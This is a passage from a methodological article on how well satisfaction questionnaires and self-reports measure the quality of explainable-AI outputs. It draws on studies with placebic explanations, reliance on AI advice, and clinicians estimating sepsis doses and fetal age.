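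Later studies did calculate alpha from users' answers. Abarca and colleagues report 0.74, and *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reports 0.746. Researchers commonly treat 0.7 as acceptable.

A high alpha does not show that a questionnaire measures what its name suggests. Eight questions about the colours of a chart could easily have an alpha of 0.9. Asking the same question eight times in slightly different words would raise it further. Adding items also raises alpha. If items correlate at 0.3 on average, alpha is 0.77 with eight items and 0.87 with 16.

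Cronbach's alpha usually describes differences between people, while a developer wants to know how explanation formats differ. If some experts are generous and others strict, their answers will correlate across items and alpha will be high, even if each expert gives the chart and the text the same score.

Alpha is also imprecise in a small panel. With 12 experts and eight items, an observed alpha of 0.86 is compatible with a true value from about 0.70 to 0.95.

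### The System Causability Scale

*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2020) introduced the System Causability Scale (SCS), adapted from the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire from 1986. The paper uses "causability" to mean how well an explanation gives a particular user causal understanding. It illustrates the scale with one physician's ratings of the Framingham risk tool, which estimates the ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from seven inputs, including age, smoking and blood pressure.

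| Statement (shortened) | Rating |
|---|---|
| The data included all relevant causal factors | 3 |
| I understood the explanations in the context of my work | 5 |
| I could change the level of detail | 5 |
| I did not need support to understand them | 5 |
| They helped me understand causality | 5 |
| I could use them with what I know | 3 |
| I found no inconsistencies between them | 5 |
| Most people would learn to understand them quickly | 3 |
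| I did not need more references | 4 |
| I received them in good time | 5 |

The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50, which in this case is 43 / 50 = 0.86.

Since the lowest rating is 1, the lowest possible score is 10 / 50 = 0.20. An expert who answers "neutral" throughout scores 0.60, which looks like mild approval. To get a score that runs from 0 to 1, a researcher can use (sum − 10) / 40. The physician's score then becomes 0.83 and the neutral expert's 0.50.

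Holzinger and colleagues warn that people often mistake usability scores for percentages, and a score of 0.86 on the SCS could be misread in the same way. Years of use have shown that 68 out of 100 on the older usability scale is about average for a product. The SCS paper gives no comparable average, so readers can't tell from it whether 0.86 is high for a risk calculator.

They also warn that the ratings are ordinal, meaning they are ordered but not necessarily equally spaced. Suppose half the experts give the chart 5 and half give it 2, while half give the text 4 and half give it 3. Both average 3.5. But if the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" represents twice as much approval as each of the other steps, a 5 should count as 6, and the chart's average rises to 4.0 while the text's stays at 3.5. Publishing how many experts chose each answer lets readers check whether a result depends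 on assuming equal spacing.

Several items suit working software better than written scenarios, because readers can't change the level of detail in a printed explanation and the researcher controls when they see it. The first item is about the data and covers completeness, precision and granularity together. *Measures for explainable AI* points out that the scale combines the quality of the explanation with the user's satisfaction.

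The causality item is the most worrying for medical studies, because SHAP values and counterfactuals describe the model, not the causes of the disease. A cardiologist who strongly agrees that a SHAP chart helped her understand causality may have misunderstood the chart, but her answer would still raise the chart's SCS score.

The 2020 paper presents the physician's ratings as an illustration and says a proper evaluation was under way. It therefore shows how to calculate a score, but not whether the score measures the quality of an explanation.

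### Newer scales

The XEQ scale has much better evidence behind it. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues designed it in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) to measure a whole interaction with a system, such as a conversation in which a user asks for several explanations. They took 33 items from the ESS, the goodness checklist, the SCS and a trust scale, added seven about interaction, and merged similar items, which left 32. Thirteen experts in explainable AI rated these for relevance, and the researchers kept the 18 that at least ten experts considered relevant.

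They then tested the 18 items with 238 people. Students watched a video of a chatbot recommending courses, and welfare applicants watched one about a system for processing applications. Each person saw either a good version or a deliberately poor one, whose explanations were less varied and did not fit the user's questions or knowledge. The four groups had 68, 70, 50 and 50 participants.

On a scale from 18 to 90, the good versions averaged 71.0 and the poor ones 58.0. Alpha was 0.956. Thirty-five of the students answered again four weeks later, and their two sets of scores correlated at 0.76. The ESS and SCS papers report no retest.

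The XEQ paper reports a difference of 1.76 standard deviations between the good and poor versions. If that were right, a simple cut-off on the total score should correctly identify which version about 81% of people had seen. The classifier the researchers trained on the answers was correct for only 63%. Their t-test implies a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which would put the expected figure at about 66%, much closer to the classifier's result. This is still a large effect, but one person's score is a poor guide to which version they saw.

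Wijekoon and colleagues assigned the items to four dimensions: learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement. But factor analysis, which identifies groups of items that people answer similarly, found one dominant factor. A developer should therefore be cautious about concluding that a tool is good on learning but poor on utility.

Some XEQ items favour explanations that make the system look good. One asks people whether the information showed that the AI system performs well, so an honest explanation of a system that performs badly ought to score low on it. The ESS avoids this problem by asking whether the explanation shows how accurate the tool is.

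Vilone and Longo revised their questionnaire after a pilot study, examined it with factor analysis and Cronbach's alpha, and compared people's answers with quantitative measures of the explanations (*Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test for the Evaluation of Explanations*, 2023). The comparison is valuable because it relates the answers to something other than opinions. An earlier experiment, *A Novel Human-Centred Evaluation Approach and an Argument-Based Method*, also introduced a questionnaire on explainability and found statistically similar scores for decision trees and a new argument-based format. The formats may have been equally good, or the questionnaire may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference.

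*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) measures how well people understand a model's inputs, with eight questions for numerical inputs and nine for categorical inputs. This could help when a panel includes people from different fields, since an engineer may not know what NT-proBNP is, while a cardiologist will. *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, by Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, presents scales that measure how transparent people find a technology and how much transparency they want.

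### Asking a single question

Many studies simply ask people how satisfied they are. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes early work that used ratings of satisfaction and transparency to compare ten types of explanation.

A single question is quick, and its meaning is usually clearer than that of a total. But an expert who misreads it or ticks the wrong box has no other answers to compensate. If the ESS items correlate at 0.43, one item has a reliability of about 0.43, compared with 0.86 for all eight. (Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that random error does not explain.)

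A panel can combine both methods. On the invented panel, each expert could answer one satisfaction question after each of the 18 explanations and complete the eight-item ESS once for each format at the end. Each expert would then give 18 + 24 = 42 answers instead of 144. The single ratings show how satisfaction varies between patients, and the ESS shows what the experts found lacking.

Homemade questions need careful wording. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) used three statements to measure satisfaction, but only one was about the explanations. The other two were about whether people enjoyed the AI agent and the collaboration with it. The researchers did sensibly skip these questions for participants who had received no explanations.

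### Yes-saying, halo effects and ceilings

Some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire states. When the ESS omits the item about irrelevant details, agreeing with any item raises the score. An expert who habitually answers one step too favourably can then add as many as eight points to an eight-item total. This mainly matters when different people rate different formats, or when a developer compares a score with one from another study.

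Even bad explanations tend to get favourable scores. The poor versions in the XEQ study averaged 58.0, above the 54 that neutral answers would produce. The bad explanations in the 2018 ESS test averaged 3.3 per item if the volunteers answered nine items, or 3.75 if they answered eight. An average of 3.5 for a new format therefore doesn't show that experts find it acceptable.

Statements with the opposite meaning can expose yes-saying, but they also cause mistakes, as the DARPA judges' confusion suggests. If an expert overlooks the change of direction and ticks 5 for "contains irrelevant details", her answer becomes a 1 when the researcher reverses the score. The SCS has a similar problem even though agreement is always favourable, because a physician who needed help has to disagree that she did not need support. A plain statement such as "This explanation leaves out something I need" is easier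 to answer. Researchers can analyse it separately and check whether anyone agreed both with it and with the statement that the explanation seems complete.

A halo effect occurs when one overall impression influences every answer. The online shoppers in the study by Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues gave almost interchangeable answers about satisfaction and understandability. Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, found something similar with 15 people who judged AI advice on loan applications:

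| Average score (1 to 5) | No explanation | Feature importance | Contextual | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 2.98 | 3.51 | 3.87 | 4.22 |
| Quality of the explanation | 2.81 | 3.42 | 3.76 | 4.15 |

The two scores differ by at most 0.17 points. Better explanations may have increased trust, or people may have rated everything higher because they liked the interactive version. The study cannot separate these possibilities, and its averages are imprecise because only 15 people were divided among four conditions. People who received no explanation still rated explanation quality at 2.81 out of 5 on average. Clinicians in the blood-product study also rated an explanation they had not seen.

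A researcher can test for a halo effect by improving only the appearance of a format. If a more attractive chart also gets higher ratings for showing how accurate the tool is, the accuracy item is partly measuring attractiveness. Cronbach's alpha can't detect this, because halo effects and yes-saying both make answers more alike, which raises alpha.

A ceiling effect occurs when scores are already so high that a better format cannot score much higher. In the study by Abarca and colleagues, the median was 4 or 5 on every ESS item. If a chart already scores 38 out of 40, an improved version can gain at most two points. Experts may offer more criticism if they are given harder cases or asked to compare formats directly.

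Ceiling effects may be less of a problem with demanding participants. The machine learning experts in that study were more critical than the novices, especially about detail and completeness, although the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). Experts may therefore be dissatisfied with a format that students like.

### Rewording and translation

Researchers often change the ESS without treating it as a new questionnaire. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) credits the 2018 paper with a seven-item scale, although the 2018 paper printed eight items. *Alterfactual Explanations* also describes a five-point scale that runs from 0 to 5, which would have six points. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* used eight items that referred to the "machine learner". The ESS lets researchers insert the name of their own system, but some respondents might think a "machine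 learner" is a person.

Translation can change the meaning more seriously. Attanasio and Mortezapour translated the SCS into Italian in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025). Two translators worked independently, a third person translated the agreed version back into English, and the main developer of the SCS checked the result. Fifteen experts then judged whether each item was necessary. Unlike Hoffman and colleagues, the researchers followed Lawshe and did not count "useful" answers. They dropped the statement that most people would learn to understand the explanations quickly, which had a ratio of only 0.08.

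After these checks, the researchers reworded three items to make them clearer. One item, originally about being able to change the level of detail on demand, became a statement about adjusting it according to the requests received. A physician could easily take this to mean requests from patients or colleagues. The back-translation could not reveal this problem because it was done before the rewording. The researchers interviewed five students about the final wording and report that the students understood it, but students may not notice a problem that arises in clinical work.

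Some printed ratios are also impossible with 15 judges. The paper gives 0.55 for one item, but the ratio is 0.47 if 11 judges call an item necessary and 0.60 if 12 do. Some judges may have left questions blank, or the figure may be a misprint.

The Italian version has nine items, and its score is the sum divided by 45, so a score of 0.80 doesn't mean quite the same as 0.80 on the English version. Attanasio and Mortezapour did not test whether people give consistent answers over time, and they recommend that others test this.

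### What the scales are good for

Despite these problems, using an existing scale is usually better than inventing one, because results are hard to combine when every developer writes new questions. Kim and Sent, in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, found that inconsistencies between studies make their results hard to compare. In a talk summarised by Stumpf and colleagues, Timo Speith counted nearly 250 properties that 160 publications had proposed for evaluating explainable AI.

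The ESS is short and covers things that matter to users. If eight of 12 cardiologists disagree that an explanation has enough detail, the developer has learned something useful without any factor analysis. The scale also seems to detect gross defects, since ratings fell clearly when explanations were bad or missing. It is therefore well suited to finding weak formats early and to comparing formats within one study, where every expert answers the same questions. A small difference between two good formats is much harder to interpret. Researchers should print the exact wording they used and give the average for each item, so that others can at least compare the items their studies share.

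A full validation for use with physicians would need several further studies:

- Physicians think aloud while answering, so that researchers can find out whether they take "how the tool works" to mean the model or one prediction.
- A few hundred people rate realistic explanations, and factor analysis shows whether the items form one scale or several. Cardiologists are too scarce for this, but medical students and physicians from other fields could take part, as long as a smaller group of cardiologists then shows a similar pattern.
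- Some participants rate the same explanations again a few weeks later.
- Researchers add small, known defects, such as one missing laboratory value or two contributions in the wrong order, and check whether scores fall.
- Participants also rate the appearance of the explanations and their general trust in AI. If these ratings predict the ESS score almost perfectly, the scale adds little of its own.
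- The same people take a test of what the model will predict for new patients, and make decisions with its help.

The last study matters most to a developer who wants to draw conclusions about more than satisfaction. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both how well people think they understand a system and how well they actually do, because overconfident users may rely on it too much.

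## Whether satisfaction follows understanding

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people rated their understanding of an AI's decisions higher when the charts explaining those decisions came with text from a language model. The text may have taught them something, or they may just have liked having it. Ratings alone can't distinguish these possibilities, so some researchers add a group that receives an empty, or placebic, explanation.

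### Empty explanations as a test

For the hypothetical heart failure patient, an informative text would be "The high risk mainly reflects a strongly raised NT-proBNP." A placebic text would be "The model predicts a high risk because the patient's laboratory values indicate one."

Suppose people rate their satisfaction at 2.8 out of 5 with no explanation, 3.6 with the placebic text and 3.7 with the informative text. Having any text raises satisfaction by 0.8 points, and the information adds only 0.1. Without the placebic group, researchers would attribute the whole 0.9-point increase to the information.

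If both texts get the same rating, the questionnaire may not have captured the difference in information, or the "informative" text may have contained very little. The researchers therefore also need to test what people learned.

The word "placebic" comes from an experiment at a university photocopier, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). Experimenters asked 120 people to let them use the machine first. They gave no reason, gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies", or said they were in a rush. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person.

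| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The rise from 60% to 93% amounts to five people, because each of those groups had only 15. The empty reason also stopped working when the favour was large. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) used the same method in four further studies to test whether people ignore what a reason contains. A physician who rates written cases has little at stake, so she may accept an empty explanation that she would question if a real patient depended on it.

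*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to AI. Thirty people with IT backgrounds used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for their mother. Eight of the ten who saw placebic explanations agreed that they understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six of the ten who saw real explanations and two of the ten who saw none. The app also recommended a salad, which the mother disliked. Four people who saw placebic explanations and four who saw real ones chose it, but nobody who saw no explanations did.

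This study was too small for firm conclusions and did not test understanding. Its real explanations also revealed little, for example that the algorithm used age, weight and height "to calculate several numbers". Its most useful contribution was the proposal to use placebic explanations as a standard baseline.

People sometimes notice poor explanations. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), participants in an image classification experiment underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. But an empty sentence about an unfamiliar subject is harder to recognize than an explanation that points to the wrong place in a picture, which anyone can see.

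### The Social Security experiment

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen combined placebic explanations with a test of learning. Their 189 US participants, 63 in each of three groups, chose the ages at which hypothetical people should start drawing a Social Security pension. Starting later raises the monthly payment but leaves fewer years to collect it. The right answers came from an online calculator.

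Everyone completed ten practice scenarios and saw the right ages after each one. In two of the groups, a supposed AI agent then explained the answer. For a single person who should wait until 70, the placebic text was "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." This only repeated an answer already on the screen. The informative text gave the person's long lifespan as the reason higher monthly payments would be worth the wait. Participants then completed ten test scenarios without explanations, with a bonus for accuracy.

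| Average error in years | No explanation | Placebic | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Test | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

Participants who read the informative texts did clearly better in the test than those who read the placebic ones (p = .0025), but their advantage over participants who got no explanation could be due to chance (p = .073). They earned significantly higher bonuses than either of the other groups. The placebic group performed about as well as the group without explanations, so the placebic texts seem to have given no useful information.

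The benefit was modest, since people with informative texts were still wrong by two and a half years on average. They were 0.53 years more accurate than the placebic group in the test, but they were already 0.41 years more accurate during practice. They may have learned quickly from the first few explanations or been slightly better from the start. These possibilities can't be separated because there was no test before the practice section.

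Participants then rated several statements from 1 to 7. Satisfaction with the agent was almost identical in the placebic and informative groups. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two groups are equal, so the researchers ran an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out a difference larger than half a point, a margin they chose. The data narrowly did (p = .048). The reported statistics imply a difference of about 0.05 points, with a 90% confidence interval that reaches about 0.49, so slightly different answers from a few people could have changed the result.

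Still, half a point was only about a third of a standard deviation, while the informative texts improved test performance by more than half a standard deviation compared with the placebic ones. Any effect of the information on satisfaction with the agent was probably smaller than its effect on performance.

The result is less clear for perceived explanatory power, which participants rated by responding to statements such as that the explanations had helped them understand the scenarios. The informative texts scored about 0.4 points higher. The difference was not significant (p = .091), but the researchers couldn't show equivalence either (p = .416). These statements are closer to the ESS than the ones about satisfaction with the agent, two of which asked about enjoyment. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that enjoyment is insensitive to information, but much weaker evidence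 that the ESS is.

People who read placebic texts were no more satisfied than people who got no explanation (p = .61). However, this comparison used satisfaction with the practice section, the only rating that all three groups gave.

Ratings were more closely related to participants' own performance than to the type of explanation. Those with larger test errors were less satisfied with the practice section (r = −.39) and rated the explanations as less powerful (r = −.32). The researchers conclude that such ratings are unreliable indicators of explanation quality. But participants had seen their errors and bonuses before answering, and one statement asked whether the practice had prepared them well for the test, so those who had just done badly could reasonably disagree with it. Researchers should ask about satisfaction before participants see their test scores, so that the scores don't influence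 the answers.

None of this shows how domain experts would respond, because nearly all participants knew little about the subject. The paper cites evidence that experts' ratings are more informative. A cardiologist would probably notice that "her laboratory values indicate a high risk" is empty, but would find it harder to notice when a medically sensible explanation misdescribes the model.

A developer could check this by showing the panel a placebic text, which explains nothing, as a fourth format. Experts who have just read an informative text will probably notice that the placebic one is empty, so some experts (three of the 12 on the invented panel) should read it first.

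The same researchers found a similar result in an earlier experiment that taught chess tactics to online workers (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*). One placebic text read "This move is the most advantageous", while an informative one pointed out that the move attacked the king and rook at once. People given informative texts did better on the test puzzles than those given placebic texts (p = .024), but satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two groups. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as incomplete, too slow or full of mistakes, though in similar shares across all groups. They did not test whether satisfaction was equivalent, so the study adds only a little support.

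### Preferring the explanation that helps less

People can also prefer an explanation that leads them to worse decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed online participants 24 photos of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients and was right 75% of the time. It explained half its judgments with four photos of similar meals and the other half with a list of the ingredients it had recognized.

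In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, 65 people made their own decisions after seeing the AI's recommendation and explanation.

| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
| Preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Making their own decision** | | |
| Preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
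| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who made their own decisions preferred the explanations that showed ingredients, although they caught more of the AI's errors with those that showed similar meals. They rated their understanding about equally with both, so asking about understanding would not have revealed the difference either. The sample of 65 people was small and the preference was only just significant, but the researchers got the same main results when they repeated both experiments.

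The prediction task also did not reveal the difference. Buçinca and colleagues think that predicting the AI's decision forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can skim it. When the researchers asked 11 other people to think aloud while making decisions, eight preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task. Experts on a panel probably also read explanations more carefully than they would at work.

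### Confidence before and after a test

People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion in people who used SHAP values to learn how a model predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan. Forty participants had a moderator on a video call, and 107 worked alone online. Both groups rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points.

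| Average self-rated understanding | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After explaining the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Seeing the test results lowered people's confidence, but taking the test did not. Participants with a moderator had also become less confident when they tried to explain the model. They may have tried harder than those working alone, since they spent an average of 10.9 minutes on this task, compared with 6.7.

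The initial ratings look too high. The researchers had told participants that a 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the inputs, yet participants answered fewer than three of the eight questions correctly on average. Guessing would have produced 1.86 correct answers. But some of the final drop may reflect disappointment with a low score on a hard test, and the participants were not experts in lending.

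*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five items adapted from the ESS with a test of understanding. Two hundred people recruited online saw curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A heat map highlighted the part of the curve that the AI had supposedly used, but it was partly misplaced for three of the four groups. After 20 practice rounds, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 more curves.

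With fully correct heat maps, people predicted 69% of the answers correctly, and 59% of them agreed that they understood how the AI works. When only 55% of the highlighted area was correct, people predicted 53% of the answers correctly, barely better than guessing, but 37% still agreed that they understood how it works.

No ESS item had an average correlation above .24 with test scores across the groups. The correlations ranged from .28 to .43 in the group with fully correct heat maps and were mostly near zero in the others. In the two groups with the worst heat maps, luck alone would account for roughly three-quarters of the variation in test scores, so no questionnaire could have predicted them well. The group with 85% correct heat maps is more informative because some of its members did well in the test, yet the group's ratings were still a poor guide to who had understood.

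Average ratings tended to fall as the explanations got worse, so they again reflected serious flaws, even though they didn't show which users understood the model.

Satisfaction can also be lower than people's understanding would warrant. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes an earlier study in which counterfactuals helped people predict an AI's decisions but didn't reliably increase their confidence or trust in the model. A developer who chose an explanation format by ratings alone might have rejected counterfactuals.

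### Satisfaction as a goal in itself

Satisfaction may matter even if it doesn't track understanding. Cardiologists won't benefit from an explanation they find too irritating to read, and people may not use a tool that feels opaque. Buçinca and colleagues accept that preference and trust are valuable and may predict whether people pay attention to an AI. They want researchers to keep the questionnaires and measure performance as well.

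Some users may need very little information. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that a placebic explanation can be enough for a patient who only wants to check that a prescription is for the right illness.

These are good reasons to measure satisfaction, but if the aim is to get people to use the tool, developers should also record how often users open the explanations. Most people who value feeling informed presumably also want to be informed, so a cardiologist who learned that she had been satisfied by a text that explained nothing would probably feel misled.

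### Testing understanding in the same session

Researchers can test understanding in three ways without bringing the experts back. The times in the table come from studies with laypeople, so cardiologists reading complicated cases may need longer.

| Test | What the expert does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | Says what the model will predict for a new patient | 25 to 53 seconds per question in the loan study |
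| Find the planted error | Says whether anything is wrong with an output or explanation | At most 25 seconds per case in the meal study, including the decision |
| Explain back | Describes how the model reaches its predictions | 7 to 11 minutes in the loan study |

**Predicting the output** is easy to score. The new patients should come without explanations, because an expert who sees all the SHAP values and the average prediction can add them up to get the answer. Some should be patients for whom the model departs from usual medical judgment. Otherwise, a cardiologist can do well by relying on what she already knows. Asking six one-minute questions after each of three formats would take 18 minutes per expert, or 3.6 hours for the invented panel.

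Finding a planted error is closer to what experts need to do at work. In the prediction experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people judged wrong examples or ingredients to be appropriate about half the time. Researchers also need to include sound explanations, since an expert who objects to everything will find every error. If the panel objects to 70% of the flawed explanations and 20% of the sound ones, the useful result is the difference of 50 percentage points. Adding a question that takes about 20 seconds after each of the 18 explanations would take each expert about six more minutes.

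Experts may notice some errors without having learned anything about the model. If the researchers swap the contributions of NT-proBNP and sodium, for example, a cardiologist may object only because the chart looks medically odd. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) used a test with a similar weakness. Participants had to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers that made the same decisions but had different explanations. The researchers had chosen images for which the more accurate classifiers gave more reasonable explanations, so participants could succeed by choosing the explanations that looked most sensible.

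**Explaining back** takes longest but shows what people have misunderstood. As *Explanation Navigator* points out, someone who can predict a model's behaviour may still have misread the explanation. In the study by Baer and colleagues, 23 people with fully correct heat maps predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, but only 12 of those 23 could name the rule the AI used. Some of the others may have understood the rule but been unable to put it into words.

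Someone also has to score the answers. Baer and colleagues had two people classify each response, and the two initially agreed on 86.5% of them. For a small panel, it makes sense to ask each expert for only one explanation, after her first format. At 7 to 11 minutes each, this would take the panel 1.4 to 2.2 hours in total.

The experts should complete the satisfaction questionnaire before any of these tests and see their test results only at the end of the session. Researchers can also repeat a question about understanding after the test. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) asked people to rate their understanding before and after six questions with right answers. The earlier rating better predicts how confident people will feel in normal use, where nobody tests them.

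## Whether self-reported usefulness follows experts' decisions

An expert who calls an explanation useful is making a claim about her own decisions, which researchers can check against what she decided. Two studies of clinicians did this, and their results seem to conflict. In one, intensive care doctors who called an AI's explanations useful followed its recommended doses no more closely than their colleagues did. In the other, ten clinicians estimated fetal age, and those who called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved.

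### Prescribing for sepsis

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) showed 86 intensive care doctors data from patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. After four practice cases, each doctor prescribed for 12 patients under four conditions. In one condition, they saw only the patient's data. In the other three, they also saw the doses that other doctors had given similar patients, an AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare the doses chosen for that patient across conditions.

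The AI had sorted past patients into 750 groups and worked out a dose for each group. Its explanation listed the five features on which the new patient was most typical of her group. This explained why she was in the group, but not why the group should get that dose. Several doctors said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible.

| Average change from the doses chosen without advice | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
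|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's recommendation clearly changed the doses doctors chose, but adding the explanation did not change them further. Doctors spent 79 seconds on a case with the recommendation alone and 83 seconds with the explanation added, so many may have barely read the explanation.

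At the end of the session, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. Doctors in training gave an average of 2.22 and senior doctors 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors' doses matched the AI's when they saw an explanation, though the paper gives no coefficient. Nagendran and colleagues concluded that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations with clinical experts.

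The conclusion may be right, but closeness to the AI's dose is a poor measure of influence. Suppose the AI recommends 100 ml per hour. A doctor who would have given 110 anyway ends up only 10 ml per hour from the recommendation, although it did not affect her. Another doctor, who would have given 300, lowers her dose to 200 and is still 100 ml per hour away, although she moved halfway to the AI's dose. Each doctor chose only one dose per patient, so the researchers could not calculate how far any individual had moved.

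A doctor may also find an explanation useful because it shows her that the advice is wrong. If she sees from the five features that the AI has put a patient in an unsuitable group, she will reject the dose, which counts as lower adherence in the study. When useful explanations lead some doctors to accept advice and others to reject it, usefulness and adherence can be unrelated even if every rating is accurate.

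### Estimating the age of a fetus

Nicolson and colleagues knew each fetus's true age, so they could measure whether clinicians' estimates improved. Ten clinicians (nine sonographers and a doctor training in obstetrics) judged age from an ultrasound image of the fetus's head, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with explanations too. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart. Judging age by eye was new to them, which gave the model a large advantage.

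The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with predictions, and 14.3 days with both predictions and explanations. The model's own error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying it. The 1.4-day improvement after adding explanations was not statistically significant. A paired calculation from the ten clinicians' published changes gives a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse.

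The explanations paired regions of the new image with similar regions in the model's training images, on the principle "this looks like that". The clinicians reacted very differently, as their comments (summarized here) show.

| Change in average error in the last stage, in days | Comment on the explanations |
|---|---|
| −7.1 | Showed where the model was looking and improved trust and understanding |
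| −7.1 | Showed where to look, but were sometimes completely off |
| −5.9 | Would give more confidence when scanning |
| −2.8 | Had no real influence, and some made no sense |
| −1.1 | Helped with the estimates |
| −0.2 | Were very confusing |
| +0.4 | Were not very useful, since proof of accuracy would be enough |
| +1.2 | Made no clear sense, so the clinician relied on personal skill |
| +4.4 | Removed any interest in the model's opinion, so the clinician stopped revealing its predictions |
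| +4.6 | Were interesting to see |

After the last stage, the clinicians rated their agreement with the statement "I found the explanations helpful in making my estimates". Error tended to fall more among those who agreed more strongly (r = −0.74, p = .014). Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the clinicians knew when explanations were helping or hindering them.

Another possibility is that the clinicians who liked the explanations followed the model more, and the model was usually better than they were. One of the two clinicians who improved most agreed with the model on 49% of images when shown only predictions and 98% when shown explanations too. For the clinician who stopped revealing the predictions, agreement fell from 97% to 69% and error rose by 4.4 days. With a less accurate model, the clinicians who liked the explanations could have made worse estimates.

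Two other clinicians agreed with the model on every image in both stages, so they had little room to improve by following it more, whatever they thought of the explanations. One of them wrote that proven accuracy was the only explanation needed.

### Classifying reliance

To find out whether the clinicians relied on the model at the right times, Nicolson and colleagues classified each estimate by two questions:

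- Was the model closer to the true age than the clinician's first estimate?
- Did the clinician's final estimate move closer to the model's?

If the answers match, reliance is appropriate. A clinician who doesn't move closer to a better model shows under-reliance, and one who moves closer to a worse model shows over-reliance. In these invented examples, the fetus is 200 days old:

| First estimate | Model's estimate | Final estimate | Classification |
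|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 205 | 210 | Appropriate reliance |
| 220 | 205 | 220 | Under-reliance |
| 210 | 230 | 210 | Appropriate reliance |
| 210 | 230 | 220 | Over-reliance |
| 210 | 185 | 200 | Over-reliance |

This method judges the model by whether it could have helped a given clinician with a given image, which avoids the awkward decision of how many days off an estimate can be before it counts as wrong.

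The classification is based on the clinician's behaviour rather than the accuracy of the final estimate. In the last row, the clinician is off by 10 days and the model by 15, but on opposite sides of the true age. The clinician gets exactly the right answer by moving towards the model's less accurate estimate, but the move still counts as over-reliance. The size of the move doesn't affect the classification either. If the model's estimate is 205, a clinician who goes from 220 to 219 is classified the same way as one who goes from 220 to 205.

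Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of estimates with predictions alone and 69.2% with explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Luck also inflates both percentages. The clinicians made their first estimates at least a day earlier, and people rarely give exactly the same answer twice, so someone who ignored the model and guessed again would end up closer to its prediction about half the time.

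A clinician who always copies the model can also score well. If the model beats the clinician's first estimate on 75% of images, copying it every time counts as appropriate reliance on about 75%, even though the clinician never judges when to trust it. Researchers should report over-reliance and under-reliance separately, along with the score that always copying the model would have produced. They should also report the final error, since the classification doesn't include it.

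### Why the results may differ

In the sepsis study, nobody knew the right dose, so the study could not show whether doctors who found the explanations useful prescribed better. The fetal age study measured error, but the model was so much more accurate than the clinicians that following it mostly reduced their error. The difference between influencing decisions and improving them therefore explains only part of the conflict.

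The questions also differed. The doctors rated the explanations in general, having seen them for only three of the 12 patients if the conditions were evenly divided. The clinicians in the fetal age study answered a question about their own estimates after seeing explanations for 65 images, so they had much more experience of the explanations to draw on. Their opinions were also sharply divided, which makes a correlation easier to detect.

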